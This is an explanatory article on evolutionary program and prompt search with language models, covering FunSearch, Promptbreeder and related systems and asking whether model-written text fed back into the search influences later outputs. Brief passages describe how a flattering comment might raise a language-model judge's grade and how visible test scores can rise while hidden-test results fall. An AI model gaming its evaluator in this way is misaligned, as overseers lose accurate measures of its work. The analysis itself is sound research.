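# Language models that write their own prompts and feedback in evolutionary search

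## How evolutionary search with a language model works

In evolutionary search with a language model, the model writes candidate solutions as programs or prompts, a separate procedure tests and scores each one, and the better candidates go back to the model as material for the next attempt. The model is called the generator, and the testing procedure is called the evaluator, which is usually ordinary code with no language model in it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which describes mathematical work with the search system AlphaEvolve, uses the same terms and compares the loop to natural selection, with the generator supplying variation and the evaluator supplying fitness.

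The method grew out of genetic programming, an older field in which computers improve programs through random edits. Researchers in that field have to define the permitted edits by hand, and edits that suit one problem often fail on another. A language model has learned common patterns from human code, so it can read a program and write a plausible variation without predefined edits. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, credit Lehman and colleagues with first showing that a language model and an automatic score can together form a self-improvement loop.

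Some later systems give the model text besides earlier candidates. AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve can let the model write instructions for its own search, and OpenEvolve can use a language model to judge the programs. The model then reads text about the search that it or another model wrote, which might let it influence its own later outputs in ways that scores alone would not allow. Testing this first requires knowing how much model-written text a search returns to the model when it judges candidates only by numerical scores, as FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, does.

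### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Google DeepMind published FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", in December 2023. The system suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of vectors with n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, such that no three vectors in the set add up to zero modulo 3. Geometrically, this means that no three points in the set lie on a line. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only for n up to 6.

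In FunSearch, the language model writes one function in a program instead of producing the vectors directly. A person first writes the rest of the program, called the skeleton. For cap sets, the skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the vector with the highest priority among those that break no rule. The model writes the `priority` function, which assigns a number to each vector. The search begins with a trivial version that returns zero for every vector.

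Romera-Paredes and colleagues obtained a function that builds a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension. Only four of their 140 runs reached that size.

The programs in storage at any moment form the population. When the model writes a new program, the stored programs it reads are the parents, and the chain of parents back to the starting program is the new program's lineage. FunSearch normally shows the model two programs at a time, so a new program has two parents and lineages merge.

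### One round of the search

A round begins with a draw from the database. FunSearch splits the population into islands, ten by default, which are groups of programs that evolve separately so that one early success does not take over the whole search. It picks an island at random, with equal chances for each. Inside the island, programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, and FunSearch draws clusters by score. If cluster i has score s_i, the probability of choosing it is

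$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right).$$

In this formula, n is the number of programs on the island, not the dimension. T is a temperature, and lowering it makes the draw favour the top scores more. It falls as programs accumulate and returns to its starting value after every N programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give defaults of 0.1 for the starting temperature T₀ and 30,000 for N in their supplement. Even at this starting temperature, where selection is weakest, a cluster that scores one point higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn, since exp(1/0.1) ≈ 22,000.

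All programs in a cluster have the same scores, so FunSearch chooses among them with a mild preference for shorter ones, measured in characters. If a cluster holds two programs and one is twice as long as the other, FunSearch draws the longer one about 0.6 times as often as the shorter.

The system then builds a prompt from the two programs and sends it to the generator. In the published experiments, the generator was Codey, a Google model with extra training on code. The generator completes the missing function, by default four times for each prompt. A typical FunSearch experiment used on the order of a million samples from a fast model rather than fewer samples from a better one.

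Each new function goes into the skeleton, and an evaluator runs the complete program in a sandbox. This isolated environment blocks actions such as internet access and stops programs that run too long. For cap sets, the score on each input is the size of the set that the program builds. The evaluator combines the scores on several inputs into one, for instance by taking the mean. It also rejects any new function that calls one of the earlier versions shown in the prompt, so each program has to contain its own code.

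At this point, the system discards programs that crash, exceed their limits or produce invalid output, and the generator gets no feedback about the failure. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, instead recommends returning a large negative score, such as −10000, when a program fails validation.

The system stores every correct program on the same island as its parents. Even weak programs enter the database if they are correct, but the system is less likely to choose them as parents for later prompts. Google DeepMind (2023) was therefore slightly too strict when it wrote, in its announcement of FunSearch, that "the best ones" return to the pool.

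Every four hours, FunSearch deletes every program on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each of those islands with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island, so successful lineages replace weaker ones.

AlphaEvolve can also use ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that *ImprovEvolve* (2026) credits to Mouret and Clune (2015). MAP-Elites sorts candidates into cells by their traits and keeps the best candidate in each cell, so an unusual program competes only with programs that resemble it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these traits.

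### What the generator reads

A model's context is all the text it receives before it writes its next output. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare their system with FunSearch and describe the older system's context as minimal, with "only previous solutions" in it. The sample prompt that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print bears this out. Apart from a title line and some import statements, it has the following form:

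```
def priority_v0(element, n):
    (code of the lower-scoring parent)

def priority_v1(element, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v0`."""
    (code of the higher-scoring parent)

def priority_v2(element, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v1`."""
```

The generator continues from the last line. It does not see the rest of the skeleton or the code that computes the score.

The prompt contains no scores. FunSearch uses them to select and order the programs, so the prompt indicates only that the second parent did at least as well as the first, not whether their cap sets had 300 and 301 vectors or 300 and 500. The system also inserts the fixed phrase "Improved version of", which can be misleading if taken literally. FunSearch draws the two parents separately, so the second may not descend from the first.

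The system, not the generator, also sets the function's name. It renames each parent and updates its docstring, the line of description under the function's name, before reusing the code, as shown in the pseudocode in the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues.

FunSearch stores the body of the function as source text and copies it into later prompts. The copy keeps the names of variables inside the function and most comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores when it runs the program. When the released implementation assembles a prompt, it keeps comments between statements but loses any above the first statement or below the last one.

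It is harder to tell how many of the comments Codey wrote, because Romera-Paredes and colleagues edited the programs in their supplement for readability. They removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added their own comments, so a helpful comment in one of those programs may have come from a researcher rather than the model.

### Model-written text in a search judged by numbers

FunSearch never changes the weights of its language model, so an earlier output can affect a later one only by appearing in a prompt or by changing which other programs appear there. Scores guide which programs are included, but the prompts still consist mostly of code that the same model wrote in earlier rounds. Even a search that evaluates programs only by numerical score therefore has self-authored context, meaning text in a model's context that the same model, or another model in the system, wrote earlier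 in the search.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch with and without evolution by having it construct an admissible set, a collection of vectors that mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch with evolution found the full set of 3,003 vectors in two of five runs. The variant without evolution gave the model the same starting prompt every time and kept the best result. It did not find the full set in any run, and its average result was clearly worse. Both versions used the same model and evaluator, which indicates that the gain came from feeding selected programs back to the model.

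The comparison cannot separate the effect of the programs' wording from the effect of selecting them by score, because removing the programs from the prompt removed both. With one parent in the prompt, one run out of five found the full set, compared with two out of five with two parents, but so few runs are weak evidence of a difference. The researchers also replaced the language model with random edits to the code while keeping the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure. Those runs stalled at least 240 vectors short of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs. A generator that can write sensible code in response to the parent programs evidently makes a large difference, though this result does not show which features of the parents it uses.

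A program's text can also contain information that its score doesn't include. In an earlier experiment, FunSearch produced a function that builds a full admissible set of 792 vectors, and the score measured only the set's size. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code, they noticed that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three and handled each group symmetrically. They then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry. The first function had raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity, a measure of how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The restricted search raised it to 2.2202.

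In that case humans read the function, but a language model with the same function in its prompt has access to the same pattern and could in principle continue it. The model also reads things that don't affect the score, such as variable names or a comment about what to try next. Two programs in one cluster may contain quite different comments, and apart from the mild penalty on length, which of them the generator reads is random. FunSearch's experiments did not test whether such comments change what the model writes. A fair test would have to vary the comments while keeping the working code and its scores the same.

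Later systems can be judged against this baseline, in which the search already returns model-written programs to the generator. Evolved instructions and written feedback add text whose main purpose is to instruct the generator or describe how an attempt went, whereas a stored program has to run and earn a score before it can return. AlphaEvolve also prints the scores beside the programs in its prompts, which shows how far apart two candidates are; Novikov and colleagues give an example. The table lists the material that a search can return to its generator.

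| What can return | Who wrote it | In FunSearch's prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | The generator, apart from the starting program, which a person wrote | Yes, normally two |
| Scores | The evaluator, by running the program | No; they affect only the choice and order of programs |
| Error logs | The software that runs the program, though a log can include messages the generator wrote into its code | No |
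| Evolved instructions | A language model, in some systems the generator itself | No |
| Summaries of past attempts | A language model | No |
| Judges' grades | A language model acting as judge | No |
| Judges' comments | A language model acting as judge | No |

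## What would count as a channel beyond the score

A channel is a way for text that a model wrote earlier in a search to change what a model writes later. Selecting programs by score and putting them back in the prompt already creates one such channel. A channel goes beyond the score if the earlier text still influences the later text when all the evaluator's scores stay the same.

To test for such a channel, a researcher can pause a search just before the generator writes its next program and make two copies of the prompt. Both copies contain the same programs and the same scores, but different written feedback. The generator then answers each copy many times. If C stands for the programs, s for all the scores so far, and m and m′ for the two pieces of feedback, the feedback is a channel beyond the score when

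$$P(y \mid C, s, m) \neq P(y \mid C, s, m'),$$

where y is the generator's next output. The new programs may earn different scores, but those scores come after the swap and count among its effects. The same test works for comments inside a program.

The generator's output is partly random, so a single output from each copy would prove little. Replacing the feedback with text of similar length and format makes a better comparison than deleting it, because deletion shortens the prompt and changes its layout. Feedback may also quote facts from the evaluator, such as an error message or a failed test case. If the replacement lacks those facts, the effect may come from them rather than from anything the model added.

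*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) reports a weaker version of the test. In that system, a judge gave each candidate a number and written suggestions. Removing the suggestions but keeping the number lowered the result on MatPlotBench, a benchmark for code that draws charts, from 59.85 to 54.30. This drop suggests that the written feedback helped. However, the experiment compared whole searches, whose candidates and scores could diverge after the first round, and it deleted the text instead of replacing it.

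Returned text can affect a search at three points:

- It can change which candidates the generator proposes. For example, advice to use a certain algorithm may make programs with that algorithm more common. Comparing two copies of a prompt detects this effect.
- It can change which candidates survive. If a system adds a judge's grade to the evaluator's score, a flattering comment in a program might raise the grade. To detect this, a researcher would submit the same working code with different comments and check whether the system still keeps it.
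- It can change what counts as success if a model writes the tests or the grading criteria. To detect this, a researcher would grade one unchanged program under both versions of the criteria.

In a system like FunSearch, whose evaluator is fixed code, text returned to the generator directly influences the programs it proposes. It affects which programs survive only by changing what the generator writes next, except that comments have a small effect because they add to a program's length.

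### How much information returned text could carry

Information theory sets an upper limit on what scores and text can each carry. Suppose a search holds 25 contests between two candidates and records only the winners. Each contest has two possible results, so it conveys at most one bit, and only if both results were equally likely beforehand. The 25 contests therefore convey at most 25 bits about fitness. Suppose the model also writes 50 tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of 32,000. The limit for that text is

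$$50 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 50 \times 14.97 \approx 750 \text{ bits},$$

or about 30 times as much.

More detailed scores narrow the gap. A four-digit score can take 10,000 values and carry up to 13.3 bits, so 25 such scores can carry at most about 330 bits. At 15 bits per token, a 300-token function could carry about 4,500 bits, so even in a search that returns only code, the code can carry far more information than the scores.

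These limits depend only on the number of possible messages. They don't measure how much a message conveys or whether the generator uses it. Fifty tokens drawn at random would reach the 750-bit limit but give the generator no useful information. Ordinary sentences are much more predictable. If each token amounted to a choice between two equally likely options, the text would carry only 50 bits, many of which might be unrelated to fitness.

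A model can also ignore what it reads. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, studied agents that store their experience as full records of past attempts, short model-written lessons, or both. They replaced each kind of text with damaged or irrelevant versions across four agent systems and nine sets of tasks. Damaging the full records usually lowered the success rate considerably, while damaging the lessons often changed it very little.

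One of the systems, ReasoningBank, stores only lessons. Removing them lowered its success rate in all four groups of web tasks that Zhao and colleagues tested. Replacing them with irrelevant advice, or even with strings of symbols, did little harm. Having a block of text in the prompt apparently helped, whatever it contained. Someone who only deleted the lessons would have wrongly concluded that their content made the difference.

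These results do not rule out a channel, because success rates are a coarse measure. An agent might solve a task differently after reading a different lesson and still succeed just as often. In a search for programs, that difference could decide which program the search finds.

### The argument that the text adds nothing

A model that summarises past attempts runs no new tests, so it seems that its summary cannot contain anything new about the task. Information theory has a precise form of this argument. Let E stand for the unknown facts about what the evaluator rewards, R for the record of past programs and scores, W for the model's weights, and M for the text that the model writes. The weights belong here because the model may have learned about similar tasks in training. If M depends on E only through R and W, the variables form a Markov chain, E → (R, W) → M, and the data-processing inequality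 states that

$$I(E; M) \leq I(E; R, W).$$

The symbol I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two sides are equal only if the text keeps all the information about the evaluator that the record and the weights contain.

For the inequality to apply, R must include any error logs, test cases or evaluator source code the model saw. Random choices in the model's wording don't invalidate the argument as long as they are unrelated to the evaluator. The inequality compares the text with the whole record, but a generator normally reads only a small part of that record. A summary of a hundred attempts can therefore give the generator information that the two programs in its prompt do not, without violating the inequality.

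*Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) gives examples of both loss and gain. In 1,750 runs on nine tasks, a model repeatedly rewrote a prompt or a short program after reading about its failures. In some runs, it read the first four failures in full. In others, a model first sorted all the failures into three to seven patterns and described each with an example.

Yang and Shi's first instruction for these summaries did not ask for the expected answers. On a customer support task, 125 of 156 summaries left out the grading criteria, which the model needed to write a better prompt. In runs where each revision built on the best candidate so far, accuracy on new examples was 0.519 with the summaries and 0.981 with the raw failures. After they required the summaries to include the expected answers, accuracy rose to 0.869, still below the result with raw failures.

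On the five tasks with room for improvement, accuracy was 0.146 higher with the corrected summaries than with raw failures after one round, and 0.173 higher after two. Runs with raw failures had caught up by the fourth round, and Yang and Shi found no detectable difference in the final results. The first round gives the cleanest comparison because all runs began with the same candidate. Even in that round, though, the summaries covered every failure while the raw version showed four, so the advantage may come from seeing more of the failures rather than from the model's wording.

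The choice of which candidate to revise mattered more than the form of the feedback. Revising the best candidate so far, instead of the original, raised accuracy by an average of 0.238 over seven tasks. Most of these tasks had hidden rules that the model had to collect over several rounds, which favours building on earlier work. The average gain on two public benchmarks was 0.088.

### Usable information

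The data-processing inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal reader with one that has only a limited set of prediction methods, written V. They measure how well the best method in V can predict Y, with and without seeing X:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

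H_V is the lowest average prediction error the reader can reach, and ∅ means the reader sees no input. The usable information, I_V, is how much that error falls when the reader sees the input. If V contains every possible method, I_V equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can increase the information a reader can use.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages. An encrypted message contains as much information in the ordinary sense as the original text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could recover that text. But a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decryption raises the usable information from near zero, even though it adds no information in the ordinary sense.

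A written summary could help a generator in the same way. Suppose the best programs in a long record all treat groups of coordinates symmetrically, as one of FunSearch's functions did. A generator might not detect this symmetry in the code while writing its next program, but it could easily follow a sentence that describes it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop the idea further. They point to AlphaZero, a system that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so classical theory implies that the trained model contains little information, although it has clearly learned a great deal. Their measure, epiplexity, considers every program P that can model the data X within a time limit T. It selects the program that minimises

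$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log 1/P(X)\big],$$

the program's length plus the bits it still needs to describe the data. The length of the selected program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a reader with that much time can find. This work concerns data for training models. Evolutionary search often leaves the weights alone, so it supports the case for written summaries only by analogy.

Neither theory guarantees that a summary is correct or that reading it helps. Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore its input, so usable information, as they define it, is never negative. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version of this measure for single cases, which can be negative when a model would have predicted better without the input. A language model cannot always ignore bad advice in its prompt, so returned text can make its next output worse.

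### Text that carries the model's own tendencies

The data-processing inequality limits how much information a text can contain about the evaluator, but not how strongly the text can influence the generator. A summary depends on the model's weights as well as the record, so it can reflect a preference for a familiar algorithm or a mistaken guess about why a program failed. It can also carry a random choice into later prompts, such as a method the model happened to suggest for the next attempt.

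*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether text can have this influence when it adds no evidence. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent. In a scripted earlier run, an agent had used the better tool, which failed by chance. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the report of the failure and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run.

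The models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time when the note was the lesson from the failed run, and 0.4 percent of the time when it was either irrelevant or a lesson from a successful run. The log and the reported failure were the same in all three cases. This meets the test for a channel, since changing only the returned text changed the outputs.

The effect was clear in six of the 11 models and reached 39.1 percent in Qwen 3.8 Max. Two of those six, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, almost always ignored a bare instruction to use the worse tool, but a lesson with an explanation could still mislead them. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading these lessons.

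Some of these choices may have been reasonable. The effect was more than four times as large in tasks where the log did not state that failures were independent, and in those tasks a recent failure might indicate a lasting fault. The lesson also mentioned the failure again, and Nakayashiki did not test a repeated mention without advice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the repetition. It also covers only single choices between two tools, whereas an evolutionary search makes many open-ended choices and tests each result.

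### Does a sound evaluator make the text harmless?

An evaluator is sound if it never credits a candidate with a property that the candidate lacks. For cap sets, no comment or summary can make an invalid set pass. One could argue from this that returned text is harmless. The argument needs four premises:

1. The evaluator measures the scored property correctly.
2. The score covers everything that matters about a program.
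3. Programs with equally high scores are interchangeable.
4. Returned text cannot change the evaluator or the rules of selection.

If all four conditions hold, returned text can change only how soon the search finds a good program and whether it finds one before the budget runs out.

There is evidence that a sound evaluator can account for much of a search's success without written feedback. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments on three reasoning and planning tasks. When the models criticised their own answers, they often did worse than if they had given their first answer. They did well without any written criticism if they made many guesses and a sound checker picked out a correct one. These tasks suit the argument because any correct answer is acceptable, such as any valid calculation in a puzzle that asks for a total of 24.

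Assuming that the evaluator measures correctly is realistic for many mathematical problems, where it can check the whole object. The assumption is weaker when the score comes from a sample of test inputs, because the score may be accurate for those inputs and still give little information about others.

The score rarely covers everything that matters. A program with a high score may be slow, hard to read or unsafe to use elsewhere, and the score reflects these faults only if the evaluator tests for them.

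Programs with equal scores may also differ in useful ways. The symmetry of a function found by FunSearch led researchers to a better result, and a function with the same score but no visible pattern might not have. If 1,024 programs share the highest score, the choice among them can carry up to 10 bits of information that the score does not determine. Returned text can influence that choice even if the evaluator makes no mistakes.

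The premise about the evaluator and selection holds if both are fixed code that ignores the written feedback, but it fails if a judge's grade affects survival or if a model can rewrite the criteria.

Misleading advice can also do harm by delaying a search, because every search has a limited budget. A system that keeps its best program will not finish below its starting score, but the advice can use up attempts that would have found something better.

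### Evidence from 121 recorded searches

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined whether high scores carry over to hidden tests and whether the same prompt leads to the same program twice. In May 2026 they published EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 evolutionary searches, and EvoReplay, software that can rerun parts of them.

The searches used five language models and four frameworks: OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, which adapts its search strategy during a run. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming contest problems in C++. Each search ran for 100 iterations, and the searches together produced 10,672 distinct programs. EvoTrace stores each program's code, score and parents, and the exact prompt the model received.

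Pelleriti and colleagues found that the searches often reintroduced deleted code. In the median run, about 30 percent of the lines the model added matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The typical gap between deletion and return was five iterations, and this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one search, the model changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and restored the old value a few iterations later.

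The paper's main text describes these lines as identical, but under the broader definition in its appendix, the 30 percent also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes that affect only comments or spacing. The lines may have come back because the model copied them from another program in its prompt or because it tends to write the same line, and the figure does not distinguish between the two.

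Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether a search would make the same discovery twice. They chose 36 points at which a search had reached a new best score and sent the saved prompt from each to a model ten times. The new programs almost always ran, but they were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. Some decline was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked the originals for their unusually high scores.

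In the replays, the same context leads to many different programs. A test of written feedback therefore has to find a difference larger than this variation. If a researcher compared one program from each version of a prompt, the two would almost certainly differ even if the feedback had no effect.

Another experiment tested how much of the progress came from adjusting numbers. A language model identified the adjustable constants in 36 programs from the middle of the searches. A standard optimisation method then tuned the constants in 24 trials per program, guided only by scores, and improved 22 of the programs. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final results of the same searches, and 13 matched or beat them. Much of the late progress on these mathematical problems could therefore have come without written feedback, although the tuning relied on program structures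 that the earlier search had found.

For the programming contests, Pelleriti and colleagues also scored programs on hidden tests that the search had not used. In nine of the 30 combinations of run and problem they examined, the score on the visible tests improved while the hidden result got worse. Some losses were only a few rating points, but ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points on a problem where OpenEvolve gained 1,606. They write that two of the four frameworks had such losses on at least 30 percent of their problems, but by their own counts it was three: EvoX with three of eight, OpenEvolve with three of nine and ShinkaEvolve with two of six. In these cases the visible score did not cover everything that mattered, but this does not show that model-written text caused the losses, since selection on a limited set of tests can produce the same result without any feedback.

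EvoReplay can also replace the context in a saved prompt, as a test for a channel requires, but Pelleriti and colleagues published only replays that left the whole context unchanged. Comparing the frameworks cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because they also differ in how they choose parents. The study therefore cannot show whether model-written feedback changed what the generators proposed. Where the saved prompts contain such feedback, a researcher could test this directly by replacing the feedback, keeping the programs and scores, and checking whether the new outputs differ from the originals by more than ordinary replays do.

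## Promptbreeder: prompts that evolve along with the instructions for changing them

*Promptbreeder*, which Fernando, Banarse and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2023, searches for prompts instead of programs. A language model rewrites task-prompts, the instructions that help it answer questions. It also rewrites mutation-prompts, the instructions that tell it how to rewrite the task-prompts.

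FunSearch prompts its model for each new program with a fixed, human-written phrase. In Promptbreeder, the model can rewrite the instructions for producing new candidates during the search, so the text fed back to it includes instructions it wrote as well as candidates.

### What the system evolves

The population consists of 50 units, each normally containing two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model reads a question with the first task-prompt and writes reasoning, then reads that reasoning with the second task-prompt and gives a final answer. In the few-shot version, a unit also holds two or three worked examples, which are earlier questions the model answered correctly. The model reads these before each new question.

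To score a unit, the evaluator draws 100 questions at random from a training set and counts the correct answers. If the model answers question i with â_i and the answer key has a_i, the score is

$$f(P_1, P_2) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i],$$

where P₁ and P₂ are the task-prompts. The evaluator has to use a language model here, because a prompt does nothing without one, but the answer key alone decides what counts as correct.

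The mutation-prompt does not appear in this formula. It affects scores only through the task-prompts that it helps to produce. The system creates new task-prompts and new mutation-prompts in the same way:

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P), \qquad M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M).$$

The plus sign joins two pieces of text. M is the mutation-prompt, and H is the hyper-mutation instruction, which reads "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

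Promptbreeder selects units by binary tournament. In each generation, it pairs units at random and compares their scores. The winner stays, and a mutated copy of it replaces the loser. A mutation-prompt therefore survives when the task-prompts in its unit do well. Two units with identical task-prompts and scores can still produce different offspring if their mutation-prompts differ, so mutation-prompts provide a channel beyond the score.

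### One prompt's route through the system

A simple example uses GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems. The texts below all come from the paper, but Fernando and colleagues do not present them as one lineage.

A person first describes the task: "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The system adds a mutation-prompt from a list of 56 and a thinking-style from a list of 39. Thinking-styles are general advice about solving problems, such as "Let's think step by step". The combined text ends with the label "INSTRUCTION MUTANT", and whatever the model writes next becomes a task-prompt. One early task-prompt was an instruction to break the problem into smaller parts, and another was "Do NOT use words to write your answer." The mutation-prompt from this step stays in the unit.

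Suppose the unit with the advice about smaller parts wins a contest, and its mutation-prompt asks for the explanation "a really good teacher" would give a child. In an ordinary mutation, the model reads the mutation-prompt together with the task-prompt and writes a simpler task-prompt for the unit's copy.

In a hyper-mutation, the model reads the hyper-mutation instruction and the mutation-prompt about the teacher, then writes a new mutation-prompt. The system immediately applies the new mutation-prompt to the unit's task-prompt, so the next contest gives some evidence of its value. One mutation-prompt that emerged during a GSM8K run, "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child", could well have come from a hyper-mutation.

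In the last route, the model reads some correct worked answers, along with a note that a friend wrote them after receiving an instruction, and guesses the instruction. The researchers call this operator Lamarckian, after the theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

Promptbreeder gives an example from AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Both worked answers begin with advice from an earlier task-prompt: "Solve like a pro!", followed by four tips (read carefully, understand, choose wisely and double-check). From these answers the model inferred a new task-prompt, which says to solve the question step by step and repeats the four tips.

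Poor reasoning can spread the same way, because the evaluator checks only the final answer. One of the two worked answers contains the false equation 89 − 9a = 9a − 89 and gives A as the answer before settling on B. Both contain an irrelevant question about the arguments for and against the statement "Good work". The question's wording closely matches one of the 56 starting mutation-prompts, so it apparently came from advice on how to rewrite prompts.

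### The operators

The table lists the operators by class. The last column gives the share of attempts on GSM8K in which the offspring scored higher than its parent.

| Class | Operator | What the model reads or the system changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Zero-order prompt generation | The task description and "A list of 100 hints:" | 12% for direct mutation |
| Direct mutation | First-order prompt generation | The mutation-prompt and the parent task-prompt | As above |
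| Estimation of distribution | Basic version | A list of the population's task-prompts in random order | 10.7% |
| Estimation of distribution | Rank and index | The same kind of list from worst to best, under a false heading | 12.7% |
| Estimation of distribution | Lineage-based | The best past units in the lineage, oldest first | 26% |
| Hyper-mutation | Zero-order | The task description and a thinking-style, to write a new mutation-prompt | 42% |
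| Hyper-mutation | First-order | The hyper-mutation instruction and the old mutation-prompt | 23% |
| Lamarckian | Working out to task-prompt | Correct worked answers | 6.3% |
| Crossover and shuffling | Prompt crossover | The system takes a task-prompt from another unit | Not given |
| Crossover and shuffling | Context shuffling | The system replaces worked examples | Not given |

Fernando and colleagues write that Promptbreeder chooses among nine operators with equal probability, but their paper has headings for ten. Unlike the others, crossover is applied after another operator, in 10 percent of cases.

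The estimation-of-distribution operators give the model a list of good prompts to continue. The system first removes near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of the prompts' meaning. The basic version leaves out the prompts' scores because, in preliminary experiments, the model did not seem to understand them and copied entries from the list. The researchers acknowledge that another group had found language models able to use such scores.

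The rank-and-index operator lists prompts in ascending order of score, so the best comes last. The model tended to imitate the final entries of a list, and an accurate heading made it too likely to write something close to the best prompt. The researchers therefore used a heading that says the list is "in descending order of score". They write that they "lied" to the model, and that this seemed to make its new prompts more varied.

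The Promptbreeder paper gives no measurements of this effect. If the effect is real, the heading works somewhat like guidance beyond the score, except that people wrote it. The success rate was 12.7 percent with the false heading and 10.7 percent with the random list, which is little evidence that the false heading helps. The lineage-based operator, which correctly labels its prompts as being in ascending order of quality, reached 26 percent, but it also shows the model a different set of prompts.

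Other systems give the model accurate scores. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), which appeared in the same month as Promptbreeder, introduces OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). In each round, OPRO shows the model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, adds three sample questions and asks for eight new instructions. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) prints a typical list, whose first prompts score 37, 39, 40, 51 and 72. *DelvePO* (2025) also shows the model past prompts with their performance, from best to worst, and describes the order correctly.

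### What people wrote

The researchers supplied the task description, the 56 starting mutation-prompts and the 39 thinking-styles. They also wrote the fixed text in each operator, such as the request for 100 hints and the story about the friend. The hyper-mutation instruction stays the same throughout the search.

Promptbreeder improves its task-prompts with mutation-prompts and its mutation-prompts with the hyper-mutation instruction, but nothing improves the hyper-mutation instruction. Tao, Wu and Wong (2026) make this their main criticism in *SePO* and therefore describe Promptbreeder's self-reference as bounded.

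Mutation-prompts are also rewritten only modestly. In each generation, half the units survive and half are new copies, so a final unit's ancestry over 20 to 40 generations contains about 10 to 20 copying steps. If the system picks each of nine operators equally often, only one or two of those steps revise an existing mutation-prompt. Another one or two discard it and write a new one from the task description and a thinking-style. The numbers will vary, and successful operators will appear more often among the ancestors of the best units, but few mutation-prompts can have been revised many times.

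### Results in 2023

Fernando and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, a Google model, and typically ran 20 to 30 generations. They then took the unit with the highest training score from the whole run and tested it on questions the search had not used.

Promptbreeder's best prompt without worked examples scored 83.9 percent on GSM8K. It was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, and the second task-prompt was empty. OPRO's best prompt, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, scored 80.2 percent. Promptbreeder's version with worked examples scored 83.5 percent, so the examples brought no gain on this test.

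GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference amounts to about 49 more correct answers. A different sample of questions would typically shift each result by about one percentage point, so "SOLUTION" was probably the better prompt for this model. The comparison is weaker evidence about which search method is better, because another run of either might have produced a different prompt.

On ETHOS, a dataset of online comments for detecting hate speech, two long evolved prompts scored 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for the single sentence "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". The evolved prompts defined hate speech and listed steps for identifying it, so some of the gain may come from the definition. A careful person could also have written a definition, but the experiment did not test a handwritten prompt that included one.

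### How much a contest over 100 questions reveals

A score from 100 questions contains a lot of chance. Suppose that one task-prompt would answer 81 percent of all possible questions correctly and another 80 percent, and that each faces its own random batch of 100. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{100} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} \approx 0.056.$$

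The true difference of 0.01 is only 0.18 standard deviations. Under the normal approximation, the better prompt wins about 57 percent of contests if a coin toss settles ties. It scores higher in about 54 percent and ties in about 7 percent. To win 90 percent of contests against a prompt with 80 percent accuracy, it would need a lead of about seven percentage points. Testing both prompts on the same questions would reduce the noise, because many questions are easy or hard for both.

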